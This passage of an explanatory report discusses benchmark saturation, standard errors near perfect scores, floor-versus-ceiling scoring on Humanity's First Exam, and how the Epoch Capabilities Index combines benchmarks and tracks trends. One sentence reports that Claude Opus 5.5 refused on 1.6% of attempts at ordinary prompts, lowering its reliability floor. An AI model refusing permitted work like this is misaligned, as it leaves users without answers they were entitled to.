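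The adapter is different, because its features exist for general use. In July, OpenAI switched on the same two features for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize answered that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September, ARC Prize had decided to report both scores. The standard score seems better for comparing models under equal conditions, but the adapter score is better for predicting what people will be able to do with a model, since customers can use those features too.

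### Why scores near the top stop separating models

A saturated test loses its power to rank models partly for a statistical reason. If a model answers a share s of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score, as an estimate of how it would do on other questions of the same kind, is

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

For a score of 0.95 on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or about one percentage point. As scores approach 1.00, the standard error shrinks more slowly than the room for improvement.

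| Score | Standard error on 500 questions, in points | Points left to gain | Points left, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.2 | 50 | 22 |
| 0.90 | 1.3 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 0.98 | 0.6 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.2 |

If one model scores 95%, another model needs about 97.4% for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level, a gain of about half the remaining 5 points.

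That calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. When both models answer the same 500, their individual answers can provide stronger evidence of a difference than the totals, but leaderboards usually publish only the totals. Suppose one model gets 475 right and the other 485. If the higher-scoring model solved everything the other did plus ten more, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 500 times. If instead it solved 20 questions the other missed and missed 10 the other solved, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

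A model with a perfect score on 500 questions could still fail up to 0.6% of similar questions, at 95% confidence. With 55 games, as on ARC-AGI-3, that upper limit is about 5%.

ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates some models that score very differently on ARC-AGI-3. In this 2019 benchmark, the first in the series, models must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Ten entries in ARC Prize's table, from three companies and dated June to November 2026, have exactly 98.5%. They include Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2, which scored 35% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The identical scores are unlikely to be a coincidence. The models are probably all failing the same one or two tasks, which would make 98.5% look very much like a noise ceiling, although ARC Prize gives no explanation in the table.

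*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* turns this kind of crowding into a number. Its saturation index compares the best score, s1, with the fifth best, s5:

R = (s1 − s5) / √([s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)] / √n)

index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the two scores, measured in standard errors. If the five best models tie, as on ARC-AGI-1, R is 0 and the index is 1. If their scores are far apart, the index is close to 0. The researchers call saturation high when the index reaches 0.7 and very high when it reaches 0.9.

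The formula has √n where the ordinary standard error has n, because the benchmarks studied ranged from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated. For a 500-question test with a best score of 0.98 and a fifth-best of 0.95, the index is 0.74, which is high saturation. With n, it would be 0.001, the lowest category.

Of the 60 text benchmarks examined, 29 had high or very high saturation. That count depends on using √n, since only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category when n replaces it. The order of the benchmarks hardly changes, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so comparisons between kinds of benchmark are more robust than the count.

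Saturation was more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5% of those over five years old and 42.9% of those under two, though the trend is not statistically significant by itself. Keeping the test data private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. One example was ARC-AGI, which the researchers described as unsaturated despite long exposure. It has since become saturated, with the ten-way tie on the first version and the five best scores on the second within two points of each other. Expert design may have delayed saturation, though evidently not for long once models improved quickly.

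The index also takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so five models stuck at 45% would also produce a high value, even though much higher scores were possible. The researchers call this stagnation and admit that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

### Right once or right every time

Stricter scoring is another way to get information out of a nearly solved test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) does this with 544 prompts that people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill.

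The Google team collected six answers to each prompt from each of 18 models. It then calculated a ceiling and a floor for each family of four prompts, based on four tries at each prompt. A model's ceiling is the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is right, and its floor is the chance that all 16 are. This ceiling describes what a model can do on a good try, unlike a noise ceiling, which describes the test.

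| Model | One try | At least 1 of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five models average 85.8% on the floor. The weakest model in the table nearly matches the strongest on the ceiling but trails it by 74 points on the floor. A rough calculation puts the saturation index at 0.89 for the five best single-try scores and 0.48 for the five best floors. Both sets of scores come from the same answers, so stricter scoring recovered some of the lost separation between models without new questions.

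About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Many were near misses. In 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the textbook solution to a familiar puzzle even though the details had changed. Refusals also lowered some floors. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its attempts, which lowered its floor by more than four points because a single refusal makes the whole family count as failed.

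These numbers need careful interpretation because Humanity's First Exam includes only prompts that at least one of several models failed, which makes it a collection of blind spots rather than a sample of everyday questions. That filter also tends to select faulty prompts, since a wrong answer key makes good models fail. A later audit removed 115 of 251 families for ambiguity, wrong answers and similar faults. The audit seems to have worked: when Claude Fable 5.2 examined the remaining failures, it judged only 3% of the wrong answers defensible, or about 0.3% of all answers.

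The comparison with people is also less direct than the exam's name suggests. Single human raters, working without tools, got 90.8% on the original prompts, less than the best twelve models scored on the whole exam. Even that figure overstates human performance, because the team had dropped prompts that fewer than three of four raters solved. Nobody tested the raters on the variants or asked them to repeat a prompt, so the models' floors can't be compared with a human floor. If a rater's mistakes fell at random, 90.8% accuracy on one try would produce 16 correct answers in a row only about a fifth of the time.

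More thinking raises the floor for some models and does nothing for others.

| Model | Effort | Average thinking tokens | One try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Low | 14 | 94.9% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Very high | 204 | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Low | 29 | 90.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 6,616 | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Low | 787 | 96.9% | 86.8% |
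| Gemini 4 Neon | Very high | 9,852 | 96.8% | 85.8% |

Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and companies count them differently, so only comparisons within a single model are reliable. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the extra thinking raised the floor from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following prompts, but only from 67% to 70% on vision prompts, where reasoning for longer doesn't help a model that has misread the picture.

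A forecaster who tracks single-try scores could easily miss a change in effort level. When GPT-6.2 Astra goes from low to very high effort, its single-try score rises by 2.9 points and its floor rises by 18.

### What 0.98 implies about reliability

Suppose a benchmark's growth curve levels off at 0.98 and models eventually reach that score. The distribution of such a model's errors would determine how often it was right 16 times out of 16 on a family like those in Humanity's First Exam.

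| Where the 2% of wrong answers fall | Families with all 16 right |
|---|---|
| On every prompt in a few families, every time | 98% |
| On the same prompts every time, scattered among families | 92% |
| At random across prompts and tries | 72% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the middle row, with a score of 97.8% on one try and a floor of 92.4%. It failed about eleven of the 544 prompts on every attempt and was nearly always right on the others. Extra thinking had removed most of its random errors, since the share of prompts it solved at least once in four tries was 97.9% at both effort levels. GPT-6.2 Sol scored only half a point less on one try, but it had more random errors and its floor is 5.5 points lower.

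If errors are random, a user can ask three times and take the majority answer, which cuts a 2% error rate to about 0.1%. If the model always fails the same prompts, asking again doesn't help, and the user has to know which prompts those are. Kelly and colleagues found that these prompts are hard to identify from results on similar ones. Among the top twelve models, most families of four similar prompts with any failure had it on just one prompt, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six attempts.

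A benchmark score also counts each question separately, while much real work is a chain of steps. If each step has a 2% chance of error and nobody catches the errors, a 50-step job succeeds 36% of the time. For the whole job to succeed 98% of the time, each step would need a 99.96% success rate. Even a perfect score on a 500-question test can't confirm that, because an error rate of 0.6% would still be plausible, and the job would then succeed only 74% of the time. Confirming the 99.96% rate would take about 7,400 consecutive correct answers on a test with no mistakes in its answer key.

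## Measuring past the top of single tests: the Epoch Capabilities Index

A harder test can separate two models that both score 99% on an easy one, if there is a way to compare results across tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 59 benchmarks into one number per model, on a scale with no maximum. GPT-5 scores 150, and by November 2026 the best model had reached 174. The method still gives each benchmark a ceiling, but a forecaster can extend the index without guessing a ceiling for it. The forecaster still has to guess how fast models will improve, and a forecast made just before the first reasoning models would have been too low.

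### How the index combines tests

Epoch AI compares its method to chess ratings, which can cover puzzles as well as players. Ho and colleagues, who developed it, give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic function in METR's formula for time horizons

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and the test is very sensitive to differences between models near that level but not elsewhere. Questions of mixed difficulty cover a wider range of capability, but *A benchmark is a sensor* notes that the results are noisier because few questions fall at any one level.

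This example uses an easy test with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, a hard test with a difficulty of 4.72 and a slope of 2, and a very hard test with a difficulty of 8 and a slope of 1.

| Model | Capability | Easy test | Hard test | Very hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.30 | 98.7% | 30% | 2% |
| B | 4.92 | 99.3% | 60% | 4% |
| C | 6.00 | 99.8% | 93% | 12% |
| D | 8.00 | 99.97% | 99.9% | 50% |

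With 200 questions in each test, A and B differ by about one question on the easy test and about 60 on the hard one. Dividing the difference between the log-odds of their hard-test scores (−0.85 and 0.41) by the slope gives the gap in capability, 0.63. The easy test is almost useless for this calculation because going from 198 right answers to 199 raises the log-odds by 0.7, so one lucky answer would count for more than the whole gap. The fit reduces this problem by minimising squared errors in the scores rather than in their log-odds, so one answer, worth half a percentage point, hardly matters.

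Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the capabilities. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare those benchmarks with each other.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. The predictions stay the same if 5 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

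### A ceiling for each test, and none for capability

If capability rises steadily, so that C = C0 + vt, each test's score follows a logistic curve in time:

score(t) = σ(αv(t − t0)), where t0 = (D − C0) / v

The score curve has an asymptote of 1, and its midpoint is the date when capability reaches the test's difficulty. Its growth rate is αv, where α is the test's slope and v is the speed at which capability rises. Ho and colleagues put v at 0.55 units a year for the best models. At that speed, scores take eight years to rise from 10% to 90% on a test with a slope of 1, and two years on a test with a slope of 4. Both curves flatten near the top even though capability keeps rising at the same speed.

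An asymptote of 1 is correct only if guessing earns 0 and a perfectly able system earns 1. Epoch AI therefore adjusts scores for known errors as well as for guessing. With a guessing floor of g and a highest attainable score of m, the formula is

rescaled score = (score − g) / (m − g)

For the first version of FrontierMath, the index uses an error rate of 43% on Tiers 1–3, so m is 0.57 and a score of 38% becomes 67% (0.38 / 0.57). If a model has scores on both versions, the index counts only the score on the corrected one.

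A wrong error rate would distort estimates near the top the most. The next table uses an invented test in which 10% of the questions are faulty and no model can pass them. The last three columns give the log-odds under the correct ceiling and two wrong ones.

| Sound questions solved | Raw score | Ceiling 0.90 (correct) | Ceiling 1.00 | Ceiling 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
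| 80% | 72.0% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 85.5% | 2.9 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 89.1% | 4.6 | 2.1 | none (above 1) |

Ignoring the faulty questions shrinks the gap between the two best models from 1.7 to 0.3, so a real advance would look like almost no progress. Overestimating the faults exaggerates the gaps, and a large enough overestimate gives scores above 100%. For example, if Epoch AI applied OpenAI's count of broken tasks to SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5's score would rise from 97% to 116%.

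The index combines 59 benchmarks, so a mistake about any one of them has less effect. But Epoch AI can correct only for errors it knows about, and the undiscovered ones all make the best models look more alike than they are.

### Fourteen points a year

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting models that came before them. The index rose by 14 points a year along the line for reasoning models, which starts in September 2024, and by 6 points a year along the other. The earlier estimate of 0.55 units a year, which covers both kinds of model, is equivalent to roughly 13 points a year.

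| Model | Date | Index | Trend line | 90% range for the next record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 137 | 133–141 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 146 | 143–149 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 | 147–154 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 155 | 152–159 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 162 | 159–167 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165 | 162–171 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by early November 2026 | 174 | 168 | 164–174 |

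The trend line ends with Claude Fable 5, so the models in the last two rows are a test of it. GPT-6 Astra scored almost on the line. Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the top edge of the range, and Epoch AI noted that it beat the trend. It scored 8 points higher than Astra, a gain that would have taken about seven months at the old rate but took about two. Small differences mean little, though, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new scores arrive. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol's score has moved from 161 to 162.

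Ho and colleagues also tested how well such a line predicts. They extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, and the following year's models scored slightly above it. Reasoning models set every record after that date, and the authors deliberately made the test harsh by choosing a date just before the first of them. The break looks larger in the later data. Extended to August 2025, the non-reasoning line reaches about 138, which is 12 points below GPT-5, or nearly two years of progress at the older rate.

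Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of progress, judging each curve by how well it predicted the following six months. For the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best, though several accelerating curves also did well. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, a single line did best. None of the eight curves levels off, so the comparison could detect an acceleration but not a plateau.

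The date and cause of the acceleration are less certain than the acceleration itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found the same month, but their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none.

### Several skills in one number

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on the index by 166 to 164, partly because it scores 170 in mathematics. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A company choosing a model to write software should therefore probably pick Fable 5.1.

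Epoch AI publishes these separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity as a partial answer. A mathematics score of 170 means a model does as well on mathematics tests as a model with a general index of 170 would. The general index also predicts most scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that it accounted for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude models scored higher than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken.

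The problem is worse when people are placed on the same scale as models. Most people find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can fit both. A four-axis version of the index, posted on an online forum in 2026, gives each model and each group of people separate ability scores for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than the same method did with one axis.

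By its estimates, the best models have passed every human group on scientific knowledge but still trail experts on abstract puzzles. If the trend continues, they will match experts in the relevant field on those puzzles by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028. A forecast from the general index would not show this difference between the two areas.

But four axes need much more data than one. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, an average of about six per participant, human or machine. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the fit found different axes. The researchers had to require that experts be at least as good as generalists at everything, and to assume that new models in a family tend to improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved some crossing dates by months and others by years. The single index is cruder but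 easier to estimate, so it seems better for tracking general progress, while the separate axes are better for questions about a particular kind of work.

### What a point measures

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a rise from 140 to 150 should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. Whether this holds depends on the curve that converts scores into capability. On a logistic curve, the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% are equal, while on a straight line the last step is less than a third the size of the first.

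Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted left-out scores about as well as the logistic curve, so the data don't determine the index's unit. An essay on an online forum compares this to IQ, where the equal spacing of the points also comes from the scoring method. Changing the curve probably wouldn't alter the broad picture, because even replacing each model's index with its rank produces a similar plot (the correlation is about 0.97). But it could change the size of a single step, or how much faster progress looks in one period than in another.

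The choice of scale has a much larger effect when one measure is in hours and the other in index points. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 5 hours and Opus 4.6's at about 12, a gain of about 7 hours that exceeds all earlier progress combined. On the index, the same step is 5 points, slightly less than the step from GPT-4o to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both comparisons are correct, because 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched, so steady growth on the index means exponential growth in hours. At that rate, a rise of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months, close to the 3.6 months in METR's latest results.

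The essay's most serious argument is that part of the acceleration in 2024 could come from a change in tests. Benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. The fit can separate faster progress from steeper tests only if every benchmark's curve has exactly the same logistic shape, and real benchmarks have that shape only approximately.

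Epoch AI's main evidence against this is that METR's time horizons accelerated too. The essay replies that METR's suite also joins an easier set of tasks to a harder one with a steeper slope. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but that doesn't settle the matter. Epoch AI suggests the reason is that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers haven't trained for. The essay points out that WeirdML is a single test, with no join between old and new. The forecasts are better supported than the explanation, because GPT-6 Astra fell on the 14-point line, whatever made the line steepen.

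### Running out of hard tests

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof". That holds only while people keep writing tests that the best models fail. If every test in the index were as easy for the best models as the easy test in the example, the scale would still have no maximum, but it would be almost impossible to tell from the scores which model was ahead.

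The estimates are already less precise at the top. The 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which is more than five months of progress. Part of the increase occurs because Epoch AI fixes GPT-5 at 150 on the scale, which makes the intervals narrowest for models that score near it.

New tests help, but not immediately. When nearly all models score close to zero on a test, their scores provide little information about its difficulty, and Ho and colleagues think the fit tends to overestimate it. Epoch AI launched the index with nearly 40 benchmarks and has since added about 20.

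Perfect scores cause a further problem, because a score of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds and no finite capability predicts it. This matters little when the fit minimises errors in the scores, but Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) recommends the new model for its better-justified uncertainty estimates. Such models generally need a probability for each score, and the usual formulas fail at exactly 1, so the analyst first clips a perfect score to a slightly lower value. The log-odds are 4.6 after clipping to 0.99 and 6.9 after clipping to 0.999. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that this choice affects the index. A forecaster who uses the index no longer has to choose between asymptotes of 0.99 and 1.00, but the index itself can depend on a similar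 choice.

### Revised tests and changed conditions

Comparisons over time also fail when the tests change. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked whether public records support the trends that forecasters draw from them. The audit covers 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, up to 12 August 2026.

Seven systems had their time horizons measured on both the old and new versions of METR's task suite. On average, each doubling on the old version corresponded to 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A forecaster who combined the two sets of results without adjusting for this could mistake the change in test suite for faster progress. METR's long-run doubling time hardly changed with the revision, so the effect depends on which models the forecaster compares.

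Costa also compared six systems' scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The slope of the relation was 0.98 in log-odds, about what one would expect if the newer test were simply harder, but it was 1.31 in raw percentages and 1.98 in logarithms of the scores. Six or seven systems are too few to settle such questions. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch between two versions of a test would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both, and recommends choosing systems that cover the whole range of scores.

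The index handles revisions better than a simple record of best scores. It lists the two versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope, and uses the models' other scores to connect them. It also draws on many sources, whereas 52 of the 71 measurements in Costa's audit came from METR alone. Costa selected that sample, so the share doesn't describe the whole field. But the connection between two versions is less reliable when few models link them, and it relies on the same logistic curve.

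The index doesn't remove differences in test conditions. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself under consistent settings, but most of the scores come from outside leaderboards and developers, who may give different models different tools and instructions. For each benchmark, Epoch AI uses a model's best result across settings such as reasoning effort. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a model can do at its best, but it means a better test setup can raise the index without any change in the model. The effect can be large. On ARC-AGI-3, which is not among the index's 59 benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 98.6% on two setups differ by 3.7 in log-odds, about three times the gap between models A and B on the hard test.
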